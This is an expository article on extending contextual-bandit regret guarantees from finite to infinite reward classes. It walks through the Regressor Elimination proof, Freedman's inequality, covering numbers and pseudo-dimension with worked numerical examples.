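# Extending regret guarantees from finite to infinite reward classes in bandits and reinforcement learning

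## Contextual bandits, reward regressors and the finite-class guarantee

A contextual bandit is a mathematical model of repeated decision making. In each round a learner, usually an algorithm, sees information about the situation, picks one of several actions and receives a reward for that action, but never learns what reward the other actions would have given. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of them has to spend coins to discover which one pays best. Companies and researchers use the model to choose advertisements, news items and medical treatments. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists Uber, Adyen and Expedia among the firms with documented deployments of one such algorithm.

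Regret guarantees bound how much reward a learner gives up while it learns. Many of them assume that the learner starts with a finite list of candidate reward functions, and the bound depends on the length of the list. The models used in practice, from straight lines to neural networks, belong to infinite classes, so a bound based on the list's length is no longer useful. Some guarantees extend to infinite classes easily, some need new mathematics, and some fail.

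### The protocol

A website has one advertising slot and K = 10 advertisements to choose from. For each of T visitors, the site observes a context x, which includes the current page, the search terms and perhaps some information about the visitor. It then shows one advertisement, the action a, and earns a reward of 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 if not. The site does not observe whether the visitor would have clicked on any of the other nine.

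Write f\*(x,a) for the true average reward of action a in context x, here the probability of a click. A site that knew f\* would show each visitor the advertisement with the highest click probability; call that choice π\*(x). Regret is the reward lost by comparison with this ideal:

Regret = the sum over t = 1, ..., T of f\*(xₜ, π\*(xₜ)) − f\*(xₜ, aₜ)

If the best advertisement for a visitor has a 5% chance of a click and the site shows one with a 3% chance, that round adds 0.02 to the regret, whether or not the visitor clicks. Some regret is unavoidable, because the site has to try advertisements to learn about them. The aim is for total regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average regret per visitor shrinks towards zero.

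The site could run a separate experiment for every possible context. Foster and Rakhlin give a regret bound for this strategy that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as the square root of K × T × the number of contexts. With ten advertisements, a million visitors and a million possible contexts, the bound is more than three million clicks, which is useless because there are only a million visitors. The learner has to apply what it learns from one visitor to similar visitors.

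A reward regressor is a function f(x,a) that predicts the average reward of action a in context x. The learner starts with a set F of regressors, called the function class, and N denotes the size of F when F is finite. Each regressor f also induces a policy, a rule that chooses the action with the highest predicted reward in each context. Different regressors can induce the same policy. For example, if one regressor's predictions are always half of another's, both recommend the same advertisements, but at most one of them predicts the click rates correctly.

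Most of the theory for regressors assumes realizability, meaning that the true function f\* belongs to F. This is a strong assumption because it requires one candidate to be exactly right about every action in every context. Theorists often relax it to misspecification, where some candidate is right up to an error ε. Others drop it and require the learner only to do about as well as the best policy in a given set, which is called the agnostic setting.

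The source of the contexts also matters. In the simplest version, contexts are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), so each visitor is a fresh random draw from one fixed population. In the adversarial version, an opponent picks each context and may react to what the learner has done so far. A site's visitors change over time, partly in response to what the site has shown them, and a guarantee against an opponent covers all such cases, even though no site faces an opponent quite like this. *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) allows adversarial contexts but still assumes that the average reward of an action in a context is f\*(x,a).

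This difference does not change the basic rate of regret for a finite class, but it can for an infinite one. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linear Contextual Bandits with Arbitrary Adaptive Action Sets* (2026) covers rewards that are linear in d features, where each context is a menu of K feature vectors, one for each action. With K = d and T at least d², menus that react to the history can force every learner to incur regret of order d^(3/4)·√T. If the menus are set in advance, regret of order √(dT) is achievable, up to logarithmic factors. Adaptive menus therefore increase the regret by a factor of about d^(1/4), which is ten when d = 10,000.

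### Why many candidates cost little

A learner with N regressors will naturally favour those whose predictions have been closest to the observed rewards, but a poor regressor can have small errors by luck. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares the problem to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. A poor archer rarely hits the bull's eye, but if enough poor archers try, one of them probably will, and that one gets picked.

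The standard protection is the union bound: the probability that at least one of N bad events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Keeping the risk for each regressor below δ/N therefore keeps the total risk of being misled below δ. Because large errors in an average are exponentially unlikely, the margin of error this requires depends on N only through its logarithm. Suppose the learner averages 10,000 independent observations between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the result exceeds its true mean by more than 0.012 with probability at most 5%. To have the same 95% confidence about 1,000 averages at once, the learner has to widen the margin to 0.022. For a billion averages, the margin is 0.034.

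That calculation assumed independent observations, but the advertisement a bandit learner shows today depends on yesterday's clicks. The proofs instead use a martingale, a running sum whose next step has mean zero given everything that has happened so far. In the advertising case, each step is the difference between the observed click (1 or 0) and the true click probability of the advertisement shown. This difference has mean zero given the past, however the site chose the advertisement. Freedman's inequality bounds martingales roughly as Hoeffding's bounds sums of independent variables, and it is sharper when the steps have small variance. It applies to one regressor at a time, so the proofs still need a union bound to cover all N.

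### The finite-class guarantee and its limits

Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012), in *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards*, proved the result that serves as the reference point for the realizable setting. Their algorithm, Regressor Elimination, discards regressors that fit the data too poorly and explores among the actions that the survivors recommend. For i.i.d. contexts and any realizable class of N regressors, its regret is, with probability at least 1 − δ, of order

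√(KT ln(NT/δ)).

The bound does not depend on the number of possible contexts. It grows with the square roots of the number of actions, the number of rounds and the logarithm of the class size. The extra T inside the logarithm comes from this proof. Foster and Rakhlin's 2020 paper gives a bound of order √(KT ln N), plus a term for the confidence level that does not involve N, and this bound also holds for adversarial contexts.

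Agarwal and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better. For every N and K (with ln N / ln K at most T) and every algorithm, there is a realizable problem with at most N regressors on which the expected regret is at least of order

√(KT ln N / ln K).

The construction helps explain why a logarithm is the right measure. Suppose a site has ten advertisements and three kinds of visitor. For each kind, one hidden advertisement has a click probability slightly above one half and the other nine have exactly one half. There are 10³ = 1,000 ways to place the hidden advertisements, so the class has 1,000 regressors. Learning about one kind of visitor doesn't help the site with the other two, so it faces three separate ten-armed bandit problems with T/3 rounds each. In general there are M = ln N / ln K such problems (rounded down). Each adds about √(KT/M) regret, for a total of about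 √(KMT), which is the lower bound. So ln N is, up to the factor ln K, the number of independent K-way choices the learner has to get right, which is nine for a billion regressors and ten advertisements.

The table gives the leading terms for K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, without constants.

| Regressors N | ln N | √(KT ln N), upper | √(KT ln N / ln K), lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 8,300 | 5,500 |
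| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 11,800 | 7,700 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 20.7 | 14,400 | 9,500 |

Growing the class from a thousand regressors to a billion less than doubles the regret bound. This comparison shows how the bound scales and isn't a forecast, because the constants matter. With its explicit constants and 95% confidence, Foster and Rakhlin's 2020 theorem guarantees regret of at most about 96,000 for a thousand regressors and 130,000 for a billion. Both figures are well below the million visitors, so the guarantee is still informative.

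The two columns differ by a factor of √(ln K), about 1.5 here. *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice* (Chase, Ito and Mehalel, 2025) closed the corresponding gap in a related problem, where N experts each recommend an action and the learner competes with the best expert. The paper shows that the optimal rate there is √(KT log(N/K)), which refutes an earlier conjecture that the lower bound with ln K in the denominator was tight. The proof uses an adversary that reacts to the learner's choices and does not assume realizability, so it doesn't directly close the gap in the 2012 setting.

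Realizability improves worst-case regret little, because earlier agnostic algorithms already had regret of order √(KT ln(N/δ)) against N arbitrary policies. It can help greatly in good cases, though. Agarwal and colleagues showed that for any finite set of policies containing the optimal one, some set of regressors induces exactly those policies and gives their algorithm regret of order ln(N/δ), with no dependence on K or T. In their construction, every wrong regressor predicts so badly that the algorithm soon eliminates it. Two classes can therefore have the same N and induce identical policies but differ widely in difficulty, so N is a safe but crude measure of difficulty.

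Some recent papers still assume finite classes. Levy and Mansour (2026), in *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits*, assume a finite realizable class. Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, compete with N policies and obtain regret of order √(KT log(2N)), up to a further logarithmic factor. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends the lower bound to learners that pick several items at once, for classes of at most N functions.

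### What changes when the class is infinite

The bound √(KT ln N) is infinite when N = ∞, so it gives no guarantee for infinite classes, which include almost every model in ordinary use. The lines f(x) = θx with slope θ between 0 and 1 form an infinite class, since each θ gives a different function. So do the threshold functions, which equal 1 when x is at least θ and 0 otherwise, for θ between 0 and 1. Smooth curves form a larger family that no fixed number of parameters can describe. A neural network with a million real-valued weights also defines an infinite class. Agarwal and colleagues call a logistic model of the click probability typical for advertising, but it has real-valued weights, so their theorem does not strictly cover their own example.

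Computers store numbers with finite precision, so every class on a real machine is finite, and the finite-class guarantee can be useful for small models. A linear model with twenty 32-bit weights has at most 2^640 settings, so ln N is about 444 and the leading term for K = 10 and T = 1,000,000 is about 67,000. But for a network with a million such weights, the leading term is about 15 million, fifteen times the number of visitors. Going from 32 to 64 bits would also double ln N, although the model's predictions would hardly change. The problem is that N counts two networks that differ in the last digit of one weight as separate candidates, each with its own chance of being lucky, when they will be lucky or unlucky together. Seldin makes the same point about the archers, that the richness of the set matters and not the number in it. The usual way to make this precise is a covering number,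 which counts functions only up to a small error.

Opinions differ on how hard it is to extend the guarantee to infinite classes. In 2012 Agarwal and colleagues expected some measure of richness to replace ln N, but warned that the step was "not completely immediate" because the data form martingales, and that the obvious argument gave a worse rate. In 2026 Levy and Mansour call the extension "straightforward" in a footnote and refer the reader to a textbook for regression with infinite classes. The difficulty depends on the class, on how the contexts arise and on which part of the regret is being considered. In the bound √(K · T · ln N), the factor ln N comes from estimation, the need for enough data to find out which function is true, and the factor K comes from exploration, the need to try actions to get those data. To extend the estimation part, one must find a quantity that replaces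 ln N, show that it controls all the functions at once on data the learner chose itself, and keep the error shrinking as fast as it does for a finite class. To extend the exploration part, one must also handle a growing number of actions. Suppose exactly one of K advertisements ever gets clicks, and everyone shown it clicks. A learner who could see all K rewards would know the answer after one visitor, so estimation requires very little data. A bandit learner needs about K/2 attempts on average, and with a continuum of actions it may never succeed. Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, removes the dependence on the number of actions when they have linear structure, but for unstructured actions has to compare the learner with a weaker benchmark, because the original problem is intractable.

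## Finding where the proof depends on a finite class

The proof for Regressor Elimination, the algorithm behind the 2012 guarantee, is short, and later papers on realizable contextual bandits reuse much of it. *Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds* (2020), for example, uses the same main estimate with different constants. Most steps of the proof work for any class of regressors, but a few depend on the number of functions in the class, and an extension to infinite classes has to replace those.

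### The algorithm

Regressor Elimination keeps a set of surviving regressors, which at the start is the whole class F. In each round t it does the following:

1. It finds a probability distribution over the survivors that explores enough (the exact condition comes below).
2. It observes the context, draws one regressor from this distribution and takes the action that this regressor recommends. With a small probability, at most 1/√T, it instead picks uniformly among all the actions that some survivor recommends.
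3. It observes the reward r and updates each survivor's average squared loss, the mean of (f(x,a) − r)² over all rounds so far.
4. It drops every regressor whose average loss exceeds the smallest one by 18 ln(1/δₜ)/t or more, where δₜ = δ/(2Nt³ log₂ t).

The margin in step 4 is the elimination radius. It shrinks roughly as 1/t, which makes it much stricter than the radius in Policy Elimination, the algorithm this one is modeled on (Dudik, Hsu and colleagues, 2011, *Efficient Optimal Learning for Contextual Bandits*).

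In step 1, let p(x) be the probability that the learner takes the action a given survivor recommends in context x. For every survivor, the average of 1/p(x) over contexts cannot exceed the average number of different actions the survivors recommend, which is at most K. The learner can therefore give a survivor's recommended action a low probability in a few contexts, but not in most. Agarwal and colleagues use a minimax theorem to prove that a distribution satisfying this condition always exists.

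Drawing a whole regressor can give lower regret than choosing uniformly among the recommended actions, although both satisfy the condition. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two actions and N equally likely contexts, where one action is always better. The class holds the true regressor and N wrong ones, each of which errs in only one context, where it recommends the worse action. Whenever a context appears for the first time, both actions look plausible, so a uniform choice picks the worse one half the time, and the regret grows with N. A learner that draws a whole regressor picks the worse action only if it draws the one that errs in the current context, which is unlikely when N is large.

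### Squared loss and its variance

The proof compares a fixed regressor f with the true function f\* through the excess loss, the amount by which f's squared loss in a round exceeds that of f\*:

Y = (f(x,a) − r)² − (f\*(x,a) − r)² = (f(x,a) − f\*(x,a)) · (f(x,a) + f\*(x,a) − 2r)

In the factored form, the second factor has mean f(x,a) − f\*(x,a) because r has mean f\*(x,a), so Y has mean (f − f\*)². The second factor also lies between −2 and 2, so Y² is at most 4(f − f\*)², and the variance of Y is therefore at most 4 times its mean.

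Suppose an advertisement has a 5% chance of a click and f predicts 3%. Then Y is 0.0384 if the visitor clicks and −0.0016 if not. Its mean is 0.0004, the square of the 0.02 gap between the two probabilities, and its variance is about 0.00008, well below the limit of 0.0016.

Both facts hold however the learner chose the action, as long as it chose before seeing the reward. They also depend on realizability. If f\* were only the best function in the class and the true average reward were m, the mean of Y would contain an extra term, 2(f − f\*)(f\* − m), which can be negative. The variance could then be large while the mean was close to zero.

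A regressor that is nearly right is hard to tell from f\*, but the link between variance and mean makes the comparison less noisy. Take a regressor that is off by 0.02 in every round. After t rounds the sum of its excess losses is 0.0004t on average, and chance moves that sum by about 0.04√t at most. The average exceeds the noise after 10,000 rounds. If one knew only that Y lies between −1 and 1, one would have to allow for noise of order √t, and the average would take 6.25 million rounds to exceed it.

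### Freedman's inequality and the fast rate

The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the basic bound for martingales, uses only the size of the steps. If no step exceeds c, the sum of t steps exceeds c√(2t ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. Freedman's inequality uses the variance as well. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, presents it as the martingale counterpart of Bernstein's inequality, which does the same for independent data. Agarwal and colleagues take their version from Bartlett, Dani and colleagues, in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Bandit Online Linear Optimization*. Let V be the sum of the variances of the steps, each computed given the past, and let b be the largest possible size of a step. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ log₂ T,

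sum of the steps ≤ 4√(V ln(1/δ)) + 2b ln(1/δ).

The factor log₂ T appears because V is random. Freedman's original inequality bounds the probability that the sum is large while V stays below a fixed number. Bartlett and colleagues split the possible values of √V into ranges that double in length, apply the original inequality to each range and take a union bound over the ranges. The number of ranges doesn't depend on the reward class, so this union bound also works when the class is infinite.

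Now write S for the sum of the means of Y over t rounds, which is the total squared distance between f and f\* on the actions the learner tends to take. Write Z for the observed sum of Y and L for ln(1/δₜ). Since V is at most 4S, Freedman's inequality gives

S − Z ≤ 8√(SL) + 2L.

The unknown S appears on both sides. Completing the square turns this into

(√S − 4√L)² ≤ Z + 18L.

The left side cannot be negative, so Z ≥ −18L. The average loss of f\* therefore exceeds that of f by at most 18L/t, so the algorithm does not drop f\*. The 18 in the elimination radius comes from this bound. If f also survives, its loss exceeds the smallest loss, and hence that of f\*, by at most the radius, so Z ≤ 18L. Then √S ≤ 10√L, or S ≤ 100L.

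So a survivor's total squared distance stays below 100L. Apart from the slow growth of L, the average per round therefore shrinks as 1/t, which is the fast rate. With the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality in place of Freedman's, the right side would have been of order √(tL) regardless of S, and the average would have shrunk only as 1/√t. Foster and colleagues later gave a more compact version of this step, showing that for a fixed f, with probability at least 1 − δ, S is at most 2Z + 16 ln(1/δ).

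### From squared error to regret

A regressor can be wrong about rewards and still recommend the right action, so the proof has to connect prediction error with regret. Suppose that for some visitor f recommends advertisement A although B is better by an amount Δ. Since f rates A at least as high as B, its errors on the two advertisements must add up to at least Δ. The learner shows both A and B with some probability, so these errors contribute to the squared distance S. The exploration condition limits how small the two probabilities can be on average. A short calculation with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

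(average regret of f's policy)² ≤ 2K × (average squared distance of f).

The factor is 2K because the condition bounds the average of 1/p(x) by K, and this average appears once for A and once for B. Since S ≤ 100L, the average regret of any survivor's policy in round t is at most √(200KL/t). The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is about 2√T, so the total is of order √(KT ln(NT/δ)). The occasional uniform choices in step 2 add at most about √T.

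The proof establishes how regret grows, but its constants are large. For K = 10, one million regressors, 95% confidence and t = 1,000,000, L is about 61.9 and the bound on average regret is 0.35 per visitor. Under comparable conditions, Foster and Rakhlin's 2020 theorem gives a bound about a third as large.

### Where the class has to be finite

The inequality S − Z ≤ 8√(SL) + 2L holds for one fixed regressor, so step 4 needs a union bound to extend it to all N. The definition of δₜ therefore divides the permitted failure probability among the N regressors, t rounds and log₂ t ranges of the variance. It also divides by a further t² so that the failure probabilities of all rounds add up to less than δ. In the example with L = 61.9, ln N contributes 13.8, the factor t³ contributes 41.4, and the rest contributes 6.7. The ln N term is less than a quarter of L, but it is the only part that becomes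 infinite when the class does.

The proof also depends on N through the contexts. The condition in step 1 averages over the true distribution of contexts, which a website does not know. Agarwal and colleagues sketch a version that averages over the contexts observed so far and justify it with a theorem of Dudik and colleagues. Once t reaches 16K ln(8KN/δ), about 3,400 rounds in the example, any distribution that meets the condition for the observed contexts also meets it for the true context distribution, with K replaced by 7,525K. The factor of 7,525 is very large, but it does not change how regret grows with T.

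The learner chooses a distribution over policies based on the contexts it has seen, so the theorem has to cover every such distribution, and there are infinitely many even over two policies. Dudik and colleagues approximate each distribution by the unweighted average of m policies drawn from it. There are at most Nᵐ such averages, so a union bound over them adds a term of about m ln N. The finite-class proof therefore already contains a covering argument, which replaces an infinite set with a finite set of approximations.

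An infinite class of regressors is harder to approximate here than in the squared-loss step because the exploration condition depends on which action each regressor recommends. Two regressors whose predictions never differ by more than 0.001 have almost the same squared loss, but they can recommend different advertisements to the same visitor. Counting regressors up to a small error in their predictions therefore works for the squared loss but does not by itself limit the number of policies. Dudik and colleagues remark that their guarantee for Policy Elimination extends to VC classes, which are sets of rules with limited capacity to label points arbitrarily, so a measure of the policy class's richness can sometimes replace the number of policies.

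The proof that a suitable distribution exists also uses finiteness, since it needs the set of distributions over survivors to be compact. This problem is minor. In the version that uses observed contexts, an infinite class behaves like a finite one because there are at most Kᵗ⁻¹ different patterns of recommendations on t − 1 contexts.

Finally, the algorithm has to list every regressor in the class. In every round, it updates the loss of each remaining regressor and solves a problem with one constraint for each, which is slow for a billion regressors and impossible for infinitely many. Agarwal and colleagues did not address computation. *Infinite Action Contextual Bandits with Reusable Data Exhaust* (2023) gives the usual remedy, a regression oracle, which fits a regressor to data so that the learner never has to list the class. *Active Learning for Cost-Sensitive Classification* (Krishnamurthy,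 Agarwal and colleagues, 2017) handles an infinite class this way.

Foster and colleagues showed how to carry out the elimination step with such an oracle. To find the highest reward that any survivor predicts for an action, they add an invented observation with a reward of 2, which is outside the possible range, and raise its weight until the fit to the real data has worsened by the permitted amount. For convex classes, this takes about log(1/α) regressions to reach accuracy α. The exploration step was harder, and their algorithm replaces it with simpler rules, which is why it fails on the example with N contexts. In 2018 they left open whether a regression oracle could run Regressor Elimination itself. This difficulty affects only running time. An algorithm can have a regret bound even if it is too slow to run, so the statistical question depends only on where N enters a union bound.

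### The difficulty stated in 2012

Agarwal and colleagues considered replacing ln N with metric entropy (the logarithm of the covering number) or Rademacher complexity (how well a class can fit random noise). They warned of a worse rate because applying covering arguments directly seemed to give an elimination radius of order 1/√t instead of 1/t. To keep the 1/t rate, they would need to control infinitely many martingales at once, one for each f, using what they called "a Talagrand-style concentration inequality for martingales", and they knew of no such inequality.

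Talagrand's inequality does this for independent data. In the form that *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory* (2020) uses, take n independent observations and a class of functions whose variances are all at most r. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap between true mean and sample mean, over the whole class, is at most

3 × (Rademacher complexity) + √(2r ln(1/δ)/n) + (range of the functions) × ln(1/δ)/n.

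The middle term shrinks with the variance r, so applying the inequality only to regressors close to f\*, whose excess losses have small variance, gives a correspondingly small margin. For many classes, repeating this at smaller and smaller distances recovers a fast rate. *A tail inequality for suprema of unbounded empirical processes* (2007) states Talagrand's theorem for independent random variables, so it does not cover a bandit learner's data.

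The 2012 paper does not show the calculation that leads to 1/√t, but one possible derivation uses a covering argument. Suppose the argument bounds the gap between S and Z by a single number for the whole class. That bound must hold for the regressor whose excess loss varies most, so it is of order √t. Regressors close to f\* then get the same margin, although their excess losses vary much less. The margin no longer contains the term √(SL), which made it small when S was small, so the proof loses the quadratic that produced the fast rate.

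Researchers have since closed part of this gap. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved a Freedman-type inequality that holds across certain infinite classes when contexts are i.i.d., and *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the combination of Freedman's inequality and a finite cover as a standard tool.

### What the slow rate would cost

The table compares the two elimination radii for one million regressors and 95% confidence. The slow radius is √(L/t), with a constant of 1, which favors it in the comparison.

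| Round t | Fast radius, 18L/t | Slow radius, √(L/t) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.086 | 0.069 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0011 | 0.0079 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000014 | 0.00087 |

The fast radius is the larger of the two until about round 16,000 because of its constant of 18. It is seven times smaller by round one million and more than sixty times smaller by round one hundred million.

The effect on regret follows from the inequality with the factor 2K. If the average squared distance of a survivor is of order √(L/t), the average regret in round t is of order √K · (L/t)^(1/4). The sum of t^(−1/4) over T rounds is about (4/3)T^(3/4), so total regret is of order

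√K · L^(1/4) · T^(3/4).

For a million visitors, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while √T is 1,000. Foster and colleagues also have a T^(3/4) bound, but it comes from their analysis of exploration and applies even to finite classes.

Policy Elimination has an elimination radius of order 1/√t and still achieves regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors. It compares policies by their estimated rewards, so the radius directly bounds the regret per round. Regressor Elimination compares squared prediction errors, and converting squared error to regret takes a square root. A radius of 1/t therefore gives regret of 1/√t per round, and a radius of 1/√t gives t^(−1/4).

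A bound of order T^(3/4) still guarantees that the average regret per visitor goes to zero, but the bound on that average shrinks very slowly. Suppose K = 10 and N is one million, and set the constants in the squared distance to 1. The bound on average regret then falls to 0.01 after about 14 million visitors at the fast rate and about 4 trillion at the slow rate.

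## Replacing the number of functions with a covering number

### Counting what a computer can store

When a class is infinite, the simplest substitute for N is the number of functions a computer can store, which is always finite. With 32-bit parameters, ln N is then about 22 per parameter. Ng makes the same argument with 64-bit numbers in *CS229 Lecture notes*. Ng warns that it is not the "right" argument, but considers it roughly correct that the amount of data a learner needs grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

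The argument requires no analysis of the class's structure, so it works for decision trees and any neural network. It also works when an adversary picks the contexts, because the finite-class guarantee does. But the count depends on the precision of the hardware and, as Ng points out, on how the model is parameterized. Replacing each weight w of a linear classifier by u² − v² leaves the set of classifiers unchanged but doubles the number of parameters, and with it ln N. Realizability may also fail because the true parameters may lie between two numbers that the machine can store.

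In *Tighter Learning Guarantees on Digital Computers via Concentration of Measure*, Kratsios, Neuman and Pammer (2024) study this shortcut for independent data. They note that bounds based on machine precision can be quite loose unless the sample is massive, because the constants are so large. They instead use the distances between points, which gives a much smaller constant but a slower rate. Covering numbers also use distances, but between functions rather than points.

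### Covers and metric entropy

A cover of F at scale ε is a list of functions, called centers, such that every function in F is within ε of at least one center. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list, and the metric entropy H(ε) is its natural logarithm. In a sup-norm cover, two functions are within ε of each other if their predictions differ by at most ε for every context and action.

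One example is the class of lines f(x) = θx, with x and θ between 0 and 1. Two lines differ most at x = 1, where the gap equals the difference in slope. The 50 lines with slopes 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, ..., 0.99 therefore cover the whole class at scale 0.01, so H(0.01) = ln 50 ≈ 3.9. At scale 0.0001 the cover has 5,000 centers, but H is only 8.5.

A packing, a set of functions that all lie more than 2ε apart, gives a lower bound on the covering number at scale ε. No center can be within ε of two functions in the packing, so a cover needs at least as many centers as the packing has members. A largest possible set of functions that all lie more than ε apart gives an upper bound, because it is itself a cover at scale ε. If it failed to cover some function, adding that function would make the set larger. *Instance-dependent Stochastic Lipschitz bandit* (Potfer and Perchet, 2026) uses both bounds to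 measure sets of actions, and the bounds also hold for sets of functions.

One way to build a cover is to round the parameters. *Approximation speed of quantized vs. unquantized ReLU neural networks and beyond* (2022) shows that if moving the parameter vector by a Euclidean distance s never changes any prediction by more than c·s, then a grid with step ε/(c√d) yields a cover at scale ε. The floating-point argument also rounds to a grid, but the hardware fixes the step there, whereas a proof that uses a cover can choose it.

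### Why a fine cover keeps the fast rate

If two regressors f and g differ by at most ε everywhere, their squared losses on any observation differ by at most 2ε. By the factorization behind the fast rate, with g in place of f\*, the difference in losses is (f − g)(f + g − 2r). In absolute value, the first factor is at most ε and the second is at most 2.

Recall that Z(f) is the observed excess loss of f over f\*, summed over t rounds, and S(f) is the total squared distance between f and f\*. The bound of Foster and colleagues for one fixed function, S ≤ 2Z + 16 ln(1/δ), holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, so the centers of a cover need not belong to F. A union bound over the centers gives, for all of them at once,

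S(g) ≤ 2Z(g) + 16(H(ε) + ln(1/δ)).

Now take any f in F and let g be its nearest center. Replacing f by g changes Z by at most 2εt. It also changes S by at most 2εt, by the same factorization with f\* in place of r. Therefore

S(f) ≤ 2Z(f) + 16(H(ε) + ln(1/δ)) + 6εt.

With ε = 1/T, the last term is at most 6. The inequality now holds for every function in an infinite class, and the only changes from the finite version are that H(1/T) replaces ln N and there is an extra constant. Adding ln T to H makes the inequality hold in all T rounds at once.

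The regressor that fits the data best has Z ≤ 0, because f\* is also in the class. Its total squared distance from f\* is therefore at most 16(H(1/T) + ln(1/δ)) + 6, and the average per round shrinks as 1/t, apart from the logarithm. Freedman's inequality applies to each center with that center's own variance, so centers close to f\* keep their small margins and the slow rate that Agarwal and colleagues feared does not arise. The Talagrand-style inequality called for in the 2012 paper matters only when the sup-norm cover is very large or infinite.

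*Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds* makes this replacement in a complete algorithm. Its confidence width contains 17 × ln(2Nt³/δ) for a finite class and 34 × (d ln(2 + ΔΛt) + ln(2t³/δ) + 1) for a class with d parameters, where Δ is the diameter of the parameter set and Λ corresponds to c above. Doubling the constant from 17 to 34 raises the regret bound by about 40%. The regret is of order √(KTd), up to logarithmic factors.

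### How large the covers are

Suppose the predicted reward is a linear function, the inner product of a parameter vector and a feature vector, both of length at most 1, with d = 20. If parameter vectors are more than ε apart, the balls of radius ε/2 around them are disjoint and lie inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes shows that there are at most (1 + 2/ε)^d such vectors. At ε = one in a million, H is at most 20 × ln(2,000,001), or about 290, compared with 444 from the 32-bit count and 887 from the 64-bit count. For K = 10 and T = 1,000,000, the leading term √(KTH) is about 54,000. With ε = 1/T, a hundred times more rounds would add only 92 to H. With 95% confidence, the inequality above bounds the total squared error of the best-fitting regressor by about 4,900, which means a typical prediction error of about 0.07.

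**Lipschitz functions.** Suppose only that the reward is a function on [0,1]^d that changes by no more than the distance between two contexts. Split the cube into (1/ε)^d cells of side ε. The function is almost constant on each cell, so a center needs only one rounded value per cell. Since neighboring cells have similar values, each new cell multiplies the number of centers by a small constant, and H(ε) is of order (1/ε)^d. No cover can be much smaller, because adding a small bump or dip independently in each cell gives a packing whose size is exponential in the number of cells. At ε = one in a million, H is of order a million for one input and a million million for two, so the scale 1/T is useless for this class.

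The term √(KTH) is smaller than T only when K × H(1/T) is smaller than T. For a neural network with a million weights and K = 10, assuming optimistically that the weight vector has length at most 1 and that c = 1, H(1/T) is a million times ln(1 + 2T). The bound then gives no information until T reaches about 200 million, or about 340 million if c is a million. The 32-bit count gives 222 million, so a cover saves very little for a network of this size. These figures leave out constants. With the constants in *Upper Counterfactual Confidence Bounds*, the threshold is about 40 trillion rounds.

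A more careful cover would not help much. In *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, Ou and Bölcskei (2024) proved upper and lower bounds, matching up to constant factors, on the metric entropy of networks with bounded weights. Earlier work had only upper bounds. A much smaller entropy requires a different class of networks. *Global Capacity Measures for Deep ReLU Networks via Path Sampling* (2019) restricts the class by limiting the size of the weights in various norms. It approximates a network by sampling M paths through it, and the logarithm of the number of possible results is proportional to M, so large networks with small norms can have small covers.

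The learner can also start from a list of classes, each containing the previous one, without knowing which is the smallest that contains f\*. Ghosh, Sankararaman and Ramchandran (2021), in *Model Selection for Generic Contextual Bandits*, give an algorithm whose leading regret term depends on the complexity of that smallest class. For finite classes, the search adds a term that grows only as ln T. Their guarantee assumes that every regressor in the classes that are too small differs from f\* by at least a fixed positive average squared error. Under this assumption, if a site's click rates follow a 20-parameter model, the leading regret term depends on the complexity of that model, even if the list also includes a large network.

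### Thresholds, empirical covers and pseudo-dimension

Some very simple classes have no useful sup-norm cover. One is the class of threshold functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at a point θ. Any two thresholds, however close, differ by 1 at the points between their jumps, so a ball of radius below 1/2 contains at most one of them, and every sup-norm cover at such a scale is infinite. At scale 1/2, the constant function 1/2 covers the whole class. If the centers must be thresholds themselves, the cover is infinite at every scale below 1.

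Thresholds can label a fixed sample of n distinct contexts in only n + 1 ways. Each threshold assigns 0 to the contexts below it and 1 to the rest, so the labels depend only on where the switch falls in the sorted sample. A million contexts allow 1,000,001 patterns, whose natural logarithm is about 13.8. The learner cannot distinguish thresholds that produce the same pattern on the sample.

An empirical cover uses this fact by approximating each function only at the sampled contexts x₁, ..., xₙ, so each center is a list of n numbers. Foster and colleagues require each function f to have a center u for which the average of |f(xᵢ) − uᵢ| over the sample is at most ε. Two thresholds that switch k places apart in the sorted sample are at distance k/n, so about 1/(2ε) centers suffice for the threshold class, whatever the sample size. By this measure, thresholds are as easy to cover as the lines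 θx.

Classes with small pseudo-dimension have small empirical covers. Pseudo-dimension extends the VC dimension, which is defined for functions with values 0 and 1 as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For real-valued functions, the pseudo-dimension is the largest number of points at which we can set levels so that functions in the class go above or below them in every combination. Thresholds have pseudo-dimension 1, because no threshold is 1 at a low point and 0 at a higher one. Linear functions of d features have pseudo-dimension d, and rewriting each weight as u² − v² does not change this, since the set of functions is the same.

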